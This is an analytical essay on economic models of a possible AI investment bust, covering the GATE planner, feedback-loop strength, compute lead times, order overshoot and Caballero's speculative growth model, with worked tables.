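The $25 trillion figure is weak evidence about the risk of a bust, because a model that misses the level of investment by a factor of thirty is not a reliable guide to how far a shock would move it. If the planner's calculation were right, even current spending would be far too low, and a year of poor revenue would be no reason to cut it. The difference between the two runs is more useful. Almost all of the drop from 24% to 15% came from doubt about how far automation can go, which cut investment by more than a third without any change in what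 AI could do at the time.

### Can the planner be disappointed?

In the default version of GATE, the planner knows in advance how many tasks each amount of compute will automate, so every investment earns exactly what the planner expected. Spending may fall as progress nears a physical limit, but the planner expects this too.

The uncertainty setting replaces this knowledge with a list of possible paths. On one path, AI eventually automates everything. On each of the others, it follows the same course until it stops at a ceiling. The planner gives each path a probability and rules paths out as evidence comes in.

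Suppose the planner sees a 25% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance that it stops at 60%, and a 50% chance that it reaches all tasks. When AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the first path, and the probability of full automation rises to two thirds. When AI passes 60%, that probability rises to 100%. It can never fall, because Epoch requires the true path to reach full automation, even though *GATE* lists "disappointments" among the things users can study with this setting.

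The planner also cannot react to bad news in the research setting. It initially underestimates the returns to research, plans once, and keeps to that plan even as the returns turn out higher than expected.

The growth model could easily be changed to let the planner's expectations prove too optimistic. If a user could make the 30% ceiling the true path, larger AI models would eventually stop automating new tasks and training would lose most of its value. Investment would then presumably fall well below the planned path. Some spending would continue because existing AI would still be worth running, but the fall would be permanent because no later model could get past the ceiling.

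GATE could produce a temporary dip in investment only if its list of possible paths included one on which progress stalls for a while and then resumes. The planner learns what larger models can do only by training them, so if it cut training after a stall, it would discover later, or never, that progress could resume. This problem does not appear in the current version of GATE. A rational planner might accept the delay if the next training run were expensive enough, so something like an AI winter could happen even without panic or debt.

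That trap would probably be weaker in reality, because several companies and governments train models. Only one of them needs to try training a larger model, and if it succeeded, the others would quickly change their plans.

### What a single planner leaves out

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommended the GATE paper for publication and called GATE "an impressive achievement", particularly for separating software improvements from hardware improvements. But Golub described some of its assumptions about adjustment costs as controversial and asked for a clearer defence of them. Golub also objected to the fixed relationship between human and AI work. AI that makes experienced staff more valuable today may later replace them, which could change how much automation is worth.

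Of Golub's criticisms, the one about the planner matters most for the investment loop. With complete markets, competing companies would make the same choices as a planner, except where their research has effects they don't pay for or profit from. These effects create gaps between private and social returns, which economists call wedges and which work like taxes or subsidies on investment. Golub wanted Epoch to study more of these wedges.

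Epoch's research wedge mainly represents companies investing too little. Golub pointed to a wedge in the opposite direction. Where the winner takes most of the market, companies may overinvest in the short run to strengthen their claim to future monopoly profits. This could cause a bust even if everyone forecast AI progress perfectly. For example, if five labs each plan to win 40% of the market, their plans add up to twice the available revenue, so at least some of them must fall short, however good the models turn out to be. GATE cannot represent this problem because it has a single planner instead of competing companies.

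### Investment that rises with output

In other growth models, output funds investment directly, without a far-sighted planner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model economies with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector helps the others. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

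A matrix can describe a network of feedback loops between stocks such as compute and better methods. Each entry gives the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock rise when another stock is 1% larger. Growth speeds up by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network, is above 1.

Two stocks can together produce accelerating growth that neither could sustain alone. Suppose a 1% increase in either stock raises additions to itself by 0.5% and additions to the other by 0.6%. A 1% increase in both then raises additions to each by 1.1%, so growth speeds up. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 1.1. If the effect on the other stock were 0.4%, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would gradually slow.

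Cunningham and colleagues apply this test to AI development. In the table, ε(X, Z) is the percentage rise in X when Z rises by 1% and all else stays the same. *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *ΔA* is its yearly improvement, and *Y* is output. *T* is training compute, *D* is data, *E* is compute for experiments, and *N* is compute for running AI models that do research.

| Channel | Strength |
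|---|---|
| Better AI improves the methods for making AI | ε(ΔA, C) × ε(C, A) / [1 − ε(ΔA, A)] |
| Output pays for training compute and data | ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] |
| Output pays for research compute | ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(ΔA, E) + ε(ΔA, N)] / [1 − ε(ΔA, A)] |

Progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths add up to more than 1. The divisor reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If past progress made no difference to the size of the next improvement, ε(ΔA, A) would be 0 and the divisor would be 1. If ε(ΔA, A) were 0.5, because past ideas helped researchers find new ones, the first and third channels would be twice as strong.

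Both economic channels depend on ε(Y, C), the response of output to capability, which nobody has measured well. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues covers only the first channel, partly because they expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. Their threshold therefore gives no direct evidence on how strongly revenue feeds back into AI progress.

The same equations could also describe a technical disappointment. Suppose AI research tools improve one part of the training process but not another, and total compute is the sum of what the two parts use. If both parts start out using the same amount, a tenfold improvement in the first raises overall efficiency by 82%. The next tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because the other part now uses almost all of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Investors who extrapolated from the spurt would be badly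 disappointed, but the model does not include investors who form expectations.

### Output as GDP or as one company's revenue

In this framework, *Y* can stand for a country's GDP or for the revenue of a single AI company. The mathematics is the same because in both cases a pool of money grows with AI capability and pays for more compute. The elasticities differ in size and in how soon they take effect.

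If *Y* is GDP, the economic channels are probably still weak. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, about $105 billion, is around a thousandth of world output. Even if AI is worth several times what customers pay for it, a better model does not yet add enough to world output to noticeably increase what the world can spend on chips.

The effect is already obvious for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that one company can spend extra revenue on compute without raising the price of chips much. If all labs did this at once, they would raise the price substantially, so the effect is weaker for the industry as a whole.

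A lab that falls slightly behind its rivals may lose many customers to them, so its own loop strength could be above 1 even if the industry's was only 0.4. That lab could keep falling behind, with less revenue, less compute and worse models each year, while total AI investment kept growing, so the failure of one well-known company would be poor evidence of an AI winter.

### When investment reacts more than one for one

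The condition in the table also assumes that a 1% rise in output raises yearly additions to compute and data by exactly 1%. The same assumption is built into the small model, where *m* is constant. Cunningham and colleagues compare this assumption to Solow's growth model, where people save a fixed share of their income.

Assuming that investment follows AI's returns is reasonable for long-run growth, but it leaves out much of what people fear in a bust. Lenders and shareholders may see a small revenue shortfall as a sign of larger ones to come, and cut their funding by much more than the shortfall. Binding contracts for compute have the opposite effect for a time, because they commit companies to keep spending even when revenue falls short.

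Changing this assumption multiplies the strength of every feedback loop that runs through revenue. The next table shows the effect for the small model's two cases.

| Cut in investment for each 1% of missing revenue | Loop strength with independent progress | Loop strength with compute-driven progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2.5% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

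With compute-driven progress, a cut in investment of just over 1.3% for each 1% of missing revenue brings the loop strength to 1, where a shortfall stops correcting itself. With independent progress, the cut has to be 2.5%. Growth models with a one-for-one response can therefore look stable even if the real industry is not. Such a strong reaction might not last, since investors who have overreacted can change their minds. But these models cannot be used to predict when that would happen, because they make investment depend on output, not on investors' opinions.

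### Compute growth set in advance

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research usually don't model investment decisions. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which inspired GATE's link between compute and automation, uses preset growth rates for the share of world output that goes to AI. The rates step up once AI is useful enough to attract notice. Davidson named the absence of profit incentives as a weakness. Investment in the model doesn't depend on earlier returns, so poor revenue cannot reduce it.

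The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, also sets the growth of compute and research staff in advance. The AI Futures Project, the research group that built it, says both grow more slowly the further ahead the model projects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the compute path after 2030, with compute doubling in 2030 and yearly growth then declining steadily to 25% in 2058. The slowdown follows this schedule regardless of how much AI companies earn.

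METR's simpler version, with 8 parameters instead of 33, also takes compute as given. METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". Its example of a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff from around 2030 and a lack of new ideas. A long investment bust could cause that slower growth, so the forecast partly depends on no such bust happening.

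The AI Futures Model began using revenue in 2026, but only as a measure of progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and uses this pattern to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding. Revenue depends on capability in the model and has no effect on compute. The compute path was also unchanged from December 2025, although one forecaster had since become more optimistic about AI capital spending.

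The index is currently rising by about 15 points a year, and effective compute grows about tenfold a year in the small model's boom. Combined with the revenue pattern, these rates would imply that 1% more effective compute brings in 1% more revenue, far above the 0.4% that the small model assumes. This is almost certainly too high for the industry, because the leading company also gained customers from rivals and from the spread of AI to new users, and the forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly for the same progress. But it suggests that 0.4% could be too low, in which case shocks would fade more slowly than in the small model.

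A model with a preset investment path can still estimate how much a bust would slow AI progress if someone enters a lower path by hand. The estimate then depends on how algorithmic progress responds. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, with no separate contribution from researchers. They choose this assumption because compute may well be the main bottleneck and because it simplifies the link between compute and progress, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Adding researchers doesn't change their result as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates, but in a bust they might not. A lab that cut its chip budget but kept its researchers would lose less progress than the compute-only assumption implies.

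## Models with delays: how spending can overshoot revenue

In the small model and in GATE, spending on compute adds working capacity immediately. In practice, a company may not see what a large data center earns until two or three years after deciding to build it.

A delay alone does not cause a bust. If the compute delivered in the small model depends on revenue two years earlier, and an electricity shortage removes 10% of the stock, orders from before the shortage keep arriving, so after two years only 0.5% is missing. Then the smaller orders placed during the shortage arrive, and the shortfall grows again to about 3% with compute-driven progress, or just under 2% with independent progress. Later dips are smaller still, because loop strength is below 1. A large swing also requires companies to build for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

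### Building for last year's growth

In the next example, capacity is the amount of revenue that the industry's compute could support, and a quarter of it wears out each year. Companies assume that last year's growth will continue, and they order enough capacity to serve the revenue they expect when the order arrives. Revenue starts at 100.

Epoch AI's You and Bye expect the frontier labs' revenue growth to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20–30%. In the example, these steps happen in consecutive years, and growth ends at 25%. The last three columns show new orders when capacity arrives after two years, after one year, or immediately.

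| Year | Revenue | Capacity (two-year delay) | Orders, two-year delay | Orders, one-year delay | Orders, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 675 | 225 | 75 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 2,025 | 675 | 225 |
| 2 | 600 | 900 | 375 | 525 | 375 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,700 | 225 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 1,125 | 2,400 | 239 | 394 | 450 |
| 5 | 1,406 | 2,025 | 879 | 703 | 563 |
| 6 | 1,758 | 1,758 | 1,099 | 879 | 703 |

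In year 1, revenue triples to 300, so with a two-year delay companies expect it to reach 2,700 in year 3 and order 2,025 of new capacity. In year 2, they cut their orders by 81%, even though revenue doubles. Revenue reaches only 900 in year 3, which leaves two thirds of the capacity idle. Orders don't pass their old peak until year 9.

With a one-year delay, orders peak in year 5 and then fall by at most 42%. With no delay, they never fall. They would also never fall with a two-year delay if companies predicted the slowdown correctly, because each company would place the same orders as it would with no delay, but two years earlier.

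If companies pay on delivery, spending peaks in year 3, two years after orders peak. It then stays below that peak for seven years, even though revenue grows every year. That is easily long enough for the investment half of an AI winter. If chips never wore out, companies would order nothing for four years.

The example is exaggerated. Nobody could fill or finance the order in year 1, which would raise capacity to nine times that year's revenue. In a boom, shortages of chips and power limit how far companies can overshoot. Large companies also make better forecasts than "the same as last year", but they still have to forecast. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it built enough capacity for 40% growth each year and got 25%, it would have about a quarter too much capacity after two years.

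### Epoch AI's lead-time forecast

Lead times also get longer as projects get bigger. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI based a forecast on this in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025).

Edelman and Ho expect investors to scale up compute in steps of about tenfold because the returns are very uncertain. After each step, the lab releases a product, and investors use its revenue to decide whether to fund the next step. Someone convinced that more compute makes better AI could pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Investors who start with a tenfold step lose about 1% of that amount if it fails. As an example of investors' caution, Edelman and Ho cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief.

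Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to obtain. A lab can rent a few hundred chips within days, but the largest projects need new chip factories (fabs).

| Main constraint | One lab's compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
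| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Edelman and Ho conclude that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. In 2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

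The five-year difference is approximate. A trillion dollars is about two tenfold steps above $15 billion, so a year per step would explain only two of the five years. The rest comes from delays accumulating, and the total depends on how one adds them up. Elsewhere in the article, Edelman and Ho put the increase at 8 months per tenfold step, not a year, and they think 4 months is also plausible.

The forecast applies to a lab's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought labs could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. After that, growth in training compute would have to slow too. Experiments might run short of compute sooner, which would slow algorithmic progress.

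Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument:

- Investors might not have to wait for a product. If benchmarks predicted economic value well, or if researchers found reliable laws linking compute to productivity, a test result could justify the next step.
- Builders can sometimes go much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years.
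- Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed everything up.
- Robots and AI systems might eventually shorten construction.

They still expect lead times to slow compute growth. They may also have missed some delays, such as the time it takes to train enough workers.

### Spending since the forecast

So far, the labs' spending has sped up. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, so 2.2-fold growth would have brought that to about $29 billion in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion that year, according to Silicon Forward's *The Compute Oligopoly*. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

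OpenAI's plans have grown as well. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion for 2026–2030, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition. If OpenAI spends that much, it could have something like a trillion-dollar cluster much closer to 2030 than to 2035, although some of the money would go on running costs and chips that wear out before then.

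One reason for the difference is that a lab doesn't have to wait for a new data center if someone else has already built one. The largest labs have grown faster than the industry by taking a bigger share of the world's compute. The five largest still used less than half of it, according to Silicon Forward, but their share can't keep growing like this for long. If the labs started with half and grew 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI expects their growth then to depend much more on how fast the world can make chips and build data centers. Lead times would start to matter, so the forecast may still come true, but later than predicted.

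Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown more steadily. It has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The newsletter also reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

The idea that investors wait for returns before each large step has matched events less well. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is more than five times the size of all the compute OpenAI had in 2025. It would almost certainly open in stages, which leaves some room to stop, but OpenAI committed to it years before it could know what the last building would earn.

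This makes a near-term downturn less likely but a later one worse. In the lead-time model, investors who check the returns before each step can lose only one step's money. Investors who commit to several steps at once get their compute sooner, but if a year's returns disappoint, they have much more already under construction.

### Booms and busts without an outside shock

The overshoot example needs revenue growth to slow for some outside reason. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe a market that swings with no outside shock at all. Their model of a single technology has three equations:

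*change in x = bz − dx*

*change in y = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy*

*change in z = αxy − cz*

Here *x* is supply, *y* is demand, *z* is investment and *u* is the size of the market. Investment creates supply, which wears out at rate *d*. Demand grows at rate *r* until it approaches the size of the market. Customers' purchases, *αxy*, depend on both supply and demand. They use up some of the demand and attract new investment. Old investment fades at rate *c*.

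In a boom, strong demand produces sales, and sales attract investment. The new supply arrives later and uses up demand faster than demand recovers. Sales fall, and investment falls with them, but the supply from the boom remains. Demand recovers only after much of that supply has worn out. The equations contain no explicit delay, but with Roman and Bertolotti's numbers, investment and supply each last 20 units of time on average, which has an effect similar to a delay.

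The outcome depends on *α*, which sets both how fast supply meets demand and how strongly investment responds to sales. With the published parameter values, supply falls to zero if *α* is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles to a steady level. Above that, it cycles regularly and indefinitely.

Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies in a network, with each linked to five others on average. A technology's market grows when its neighbours have more demand than it does:

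*change in u = σ × (neighbours' demand − own demand), or zero if this is negative*

A rise in demand for chips, for instance, could enlarge the market for AI models, and vice versa. The diffusion rate *σ* sets how quickly this happens. With *α* at 0.001, the network settles after one overshoot if *σ* is also 0.001, but goes through booms and busts at irregular intervals if *σ* is 0.005. Two simulations that begin with almost the same demand soon look very different, so even someone who knew the equations couldn't predict the date of the next bust. Eventually demand falls to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at lower values of *α* and *σ*, because a boom in one hub spreads to many neighbours at once.

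When the network is unstable, the market keeps growing, and each boom and bust is generally larger than the last. This is partly because demand recovers quickly in a large market, which attracts a faster rush of investment. A larger market may also be less stable, because in the single-technology equations the value of *α* at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to *u*. If the market becomes five times as large, that value falls from about 0.005 to about 0.001, so investors could cause a bust without changing their behavior.

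Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, and they see similarities with the collapse of the 1980s. But they did not fit their model to AI data. They chose its parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and compared the results by eye with charts of computer chips, language models and sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021. Many models can produce irregular peaks, so a resemblance to NFT sales is weak evidence about AI.

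The model also has no separate variable for capability. Investment adds supply but never improves the product, so the model excludes the main argument that a dip would be temporary, which is that better AI could end it. The treatment of demand also fits AI poorly. Roman and Bertolotti compare demand to hunger, which a meal satisfies for a while, but a company that finds a coding agent useful is more likely to buy more of it than to stop for a few years.

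They recommend policies that spread innovation more widely between fields, partly through open standards, but in their simulations a higher diffusion rate is one of the two things that make the network unstable. They argue that open standards would also steady the network by making it less dependent on a few hubs. The published simulations don't show which effect is stronger, though the model could be used to test this.

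### Confidence moves faster than adoption

In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) maps a wider set of feedback loops for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The map is a causal loop diagram, which joins quantities with arrows. An arrow is positive if the two quantities it joins move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. A loop reinforces a change if it has no negative arrows or an even number of them, and counteracts the change if it has an odd number.

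Goswami finds two reinforcing loops. In the speculative loop, an exciting story about AI brings the labs funding, which pays for data centers and chips. Chip makers then invest some of their revenue in their own customers, and the resulting sales make the story more convincing. In the adoption loop, AI revenue leads hyperscalers to build more, which makes AI cheaper, so more organisations pay to use it. The speculative loop can run for years on confidence alone, while the adoption loop works only as fast as organisations retrain staff and change how they work. If confidence collapses before adoption catches up, there is too little revenue to sustain investment.

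Six other loops counteract growth:

- Investors lose confidence when the gap between spending and revenue becomes too obvious.
- More efficient AI needs fewer chips for each task and lowers the price companies can charge.
- Trouble at one company spreads to others through their shared financing.
- Free open models take customers from paid ones.
- Data centers push up electricity prices.
- Governments respond to the concentration of AI with measures such as export controls.

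Most of these effects work slowly, so spending can run far ahead of revenue. The exceptions are shared financing and government action, which can change things suddenly. Open models also have an opposite effect, since cheap AI speeds up adoption.

The diagram includes causes that the equations above leave out, but Goswami, who used AI tools in the loop analysis, does not estimate the strength or speed of any arrow. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether the counteracting loops would stop a fall after six months or six years. Still, the difference in speed matches the overshoot example, in which a correction that arrives late is also too large. Goswami considers the rate of adoption the most important thing to change. In the worst scenario, Goswami expects a winter of two to four years.

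### Which delays cushion a downturn

Signed contracts are the largest cushion. The Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion of future commitments at nine large technology companies, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included $1.9 trillion in purchases and $1.2 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. The companies had made about $600 billion in capital expenditures over the previous year. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $811 billion in June to $924 billion in September.

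These totals do not mean that spending is safe for five years. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, examined similar commitments at five companies and found payments spread over periods of one to thirty years. Payments on some long leases do not start until 2028 or 2029. The cushion in a downturn depends on the amount due in the first two years, which is much smaller than the total.

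An owner who has spent $7 billion on a $10 billion project will finish it if it will be worth more than the remaining $3 billion, even if they regret starting. This reason to keep spending is weaker for a half-built AI data center, because most of the cost comes late. By Fitzgerald's account, servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure, and buildings 35%. A company could finish the building, connect the power and put off buying the chips, unless it had also promised to buy them.

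Both kinds of cushion sustain spending on compute but not on staff. A lab that must pay for its compute while revenue is weak has to cut other costs, and laying off researchers may be easier than getting out of a data center contract. Capital spending could therefore stay high even after research has started to shrink.

The same contracts can also prolong a downturn. In the overshoot example, capacity triples in the year after companies cut their orders, and most of the later slump is a wait for demand to catch up. Contracts give revenue time to recover before spending falls if it is only slightly below plan, but if the shortfall is large, they add to a surplus that customers may need years to use.

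Slow adoption has no such benefit. It delays the revenue that would bring investors back, even when the models are already good enough. Building power plants is another long delay. Edelman and Ho allow two to three years for a very large plant, while Goswami estimates three to five years for gas plants and five to ten for nuclear plants. A plant designed for one data center is hard to use elsewhere if that data center never opens.

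Restarting would probably be quicker than the original build. A company with an empty building and a power connection needs only chips, which take about six months to buy at moderate scale. But if chip makers cancelled new fabs during a slump, chips could be short for four or five years in a later boom.

The delay between ordering chips and receiving them is the most useful one for the labs. Chips ordered during the boom would keep arriving for a year or two after confidence fell, and researchers could use them to train better models. If those models brought in new revenue before the deliveries ended, the downturn might end before much of it appeared in spending figures. This is possible, since coding agents raised revenue within months once they were good enough. Revenue from large organisations that have to rebuild their systems around AI would take much longer to arrive, so a recovery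 that depended on it would probably come too late.

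## Models with beliefs: how valuations can sustain or end a boom

In the overshoot example, companies misjudged future revenue, but their forecasts did not change what customers would pay. Beliefs about an outcome can also affect that outcome. If investors expect AI to be very profitable, AI companies can raise money cheaply and build more, and the extra capacity may change how profitable AI turns out to be.

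Economists describe the first part of this process with Tobin's *q*, the market value of a company's buildings and equipment divided by the cost of replacing them. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build. If investors value a finished one at $12 billion, *q* is 1.2 and the builder gains $2 billion. If they value it at $9 billion, *q* is 0.9, and a company that wants a data center can buy an existing one for less than it would cost to build. In these models, investment therefore follows market valuation, which is one of the four investment rules.

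More data centers normally make each one less valuable, because they compete for the same customers. Investors' optimism can be self-fulfilling only if building also raises the value of capacity in some way, and by more than competition lowers it.

### A model of the 1990s boom

*Speculative Growth* (Caballero, Farhi and Hammour, 2006) looks for such an effect in the United States in the 1990s, when share prices and investment both rose sharply. So much investment should have made money scarcer and pushed interest rates up, but long-term rates after inflation averaged about two percentage points lower than in the 1980s. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, and the paper estimates that the fall in rates could explain over half of the rise in broad share prices in the second half of the decade.

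They proposed that a boom can eventually bring in more money than it uses. Tax revenue rises, so the government borrows less, foreign investors send their savings, and technical progress makes new equipment cheaper. If these effects are strong enough, the economy can settle with either little capital and high interest rates or more capital and low rates.

Moving from the lower level to the higher one requires a stock market boom. If companies could add equipment instantly at a constant cost, the equipment's market value would never rise above that cost, and nobody would profit from investing early. If expansion were extremely costly, nobody could afford the boom. The transition works only between these extremes. It can also collapse without bad news about the economy if investors come to expect that others will stop investing.

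Caballero and colleagues built the model to reproduce the 1990s, so its resemblance to that decade is not independent evidence for it. Their explanation also relied on government surpluses and foreign savings, which may not accompany an AI boom.

### How AI could create two lasting outcomes

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) argues that AI could produce the same feedback by changing who earns the economy's income. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper in January and a heavily revised version in July.

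Capital in this model means all the economy's buildings and equipment, including AI systems. Output depends on conventional capital and on work, and AI capital adds to the supply of work:

*Y = A × Kc^α × N^(1 − α)*, with *N = 1 + γKa*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is general productivity, *Kc* is conventional capital and *Ka* is AI capital. The human workforce is set to 1, and *γ* is the amount of human work that one unit of AI capital can do. The exponent *α* sets how much output depends on conventional capital.

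Normally each extra machine earns less than the last, because there are fewer workers per machine. AI capital does the work that the missing workers would have done. While companies are deploying AI, they add AI and conventional capital in step, and the yearly payout on each unit of capital stays the same. The payout starts to fall again once AI reaches a limit, which might be a lack of data, power or organisations able to use it.

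AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share of their income as they become wealthier. More saving lowers the long-run interest rate:

*interest rate = ρ/(1 + θW)*

*W* is the owners' wealth, *ρ* measures their impatience to spend, and *θ* measures how much they value wealth for its own sake.

Valuations determine how fast capital grows:

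*growth rate of K = ψ ln q − δ*

*K* is total capital, *δ* is the rate at which it wears out, and *ψ* is how strongly investment responds to valuations. Capital stops growing when *q* falls to exp(*δ*/*ψ*), written *q̄*, because investment then only replaces what wears out. At that valuation, owners will hold the existing capital only if it pays enough to cover wear and interest:

*required payout = q̄ × [δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)]*

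The required payout falls as capital grows, because owners become wealthier and accept a lower return. Two lasting outcomes are possible if

*required payout when AI deployment starts > actual payout during deployment > required payout when AI reaches its limit*

The first inequality means that AI does not pay for itself when capital is scarce and interest rates are high, so the economy can stay at a low level of capital, *KL*. The second means that AI does pay for itself once enough capital has brought interest rates down, so the economy can also stay at a high level, *KH*. A threshold, *KM*, lies between them. The actual and required payouts are also equal there, but a small move away from it grows. If owners did not save more as they became richer (*θ* = 0), the required payout would be constant and there would normally be only one outcome.

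The two versions use different numbers. The interest rates in the table follow from the formula above.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Required payout when AI deployment starts | 6.2% | 9.04% |
| Actual payout during deployment | 5.8% | 8.90% |
| Required payout when AI reaches its limit | 5.6% | 8.68% |
| Low level of capital, *KL* | 0.224 | 1.150 |
| Threshold, *KM* | 0.384 | 1.280 |
| High level of capital, *KH* | 0.790 | 1.534 |
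| Interest rate at the low level | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Interest rate at the high level | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Capital that wears out each year | 5% | 5% |

Caballero called the January values a "baseline calibration" but gave no data to support them, and in July he described the new ones as illustrative. The two sets suggest very different stakes, since the high outcome has 3.5 times as much capital as the low one with the January values but only a third more with the July values.

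### Two versions of the same boom

In the January version, optimism can be rational. If all investors expect the economy to reach the high outcome, valuations jump, companies invest, interest rates eventually fall, and the high valuations turn out to be justified. But if investors lose confidence partway, valuations drop, investment collapses and the economy returns to the low outcome, which justifies their pessimism too. Bad news about AI, a financial shock or a change of mood could trigger the collapse, even if AI is as useful as before.

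Caballero put the point more simply in a December 2025 draft, answering "both yes and no" to the question of whether AI valuations are a bubble. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, posted the January abstract in February in *You gotta' believe!* (2026).

Caballero's 13 May version still had the self-justifying crash as its main result. By 11 June, Caballero had replaced it with an account in which rational investors who start at the low outcome stay there. A rational price path to the high outcome exists only if the economy already has more capital than the threshold. For the economy to reach that threshold, investors must overestimate what capital will earn, and prices must later fall.

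The January version approximated owners' spending in a way that is accurate only near the low outcome, whereas Caballero's July version calculates it from the income left after investment. The July version also explains where optimism comes from and how it fades, because investors start with a high estimate of AI's returns and revise it as evidence arrives. Their initial estimate may have been reasonable, since nobody knows what a new technology will earn.

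The revision changes what a crash would mean for AI. In the January version, a crash changes only opinions, so a return of optimism could suddenly put the economy back on the path to the high outcome. In the July version, investors lower their estimate because of evidence, and they give each new observation less weight as evidence builds up. One good result after a crash would therefore persuade them less than it would have at the start. An impressive new AI model might still restore confidence quickly if investors saw it as a new technology and started their estimate over.

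### Early and late corrections

In the July version, the outcome depends on whether capital passes the threshold before optimism fades. Once AI deployment has begun, the smallest overestimate that keeps the boom going is

*required belief = θ × (actual payout − q̄δ) × (KM − K)*

The belief is an extra yearly return that investors expect but do not get. With the July numbers, it must be at least 0.29 percentage points at the start. This minimum stays the same until deployment begins, then shrinks as capital grows and reaches zero at the threshold. From then on, the economy can reach the high outcome without investors overestimating returns.

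Meanwhile the actual belief fades:

*belief after t years = starting belief/(1 + ht)*

where *h* is how quickly investors learn at the start. A strong belief is not enough if they learn too fast, because building takes time. The owners pay for new capital by spending less on themselves. Even if they spent almost nothing, the July numbers would let capital grow by only about 2.5% a year. The threshold is 11% above the starting level, so capital needs more than four years to reach it.

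If the correction comes before the threshold, valuations drop sharply and investment no longer replaces all the capital that wears out, so the capital built during the boom gradually shrinks back to the low level. If the correction comes after the threshold, valuations also fall, but investment still more than replaces the capital that wears out, so capital keeps growing until the economy reaches the high outcome. In either case, owners lose money when prices correct, but wages never fall below their starting level.

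Caballero illustrates this with two simulated booms that both start with investors expecting an extra 5 percentage points of return. In the successful boom, investors learn so slowly that this expected extra return takes 20 years to halve, while in the failed one it halves in a year. But learning slows down, so even in the failed boom the expected extra return takes about 16 years to fall below 0.29 points, and the crash comes after that. The simulations show how the race works, but not when an AI crash might come.

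Falling share prices, like those of autumn 2026, are consistent with either kind of correction. A better sign is whether companies still buy more capital than they retire. Their stock of compute could keep growing even after a severe cut, as it did in the small model.

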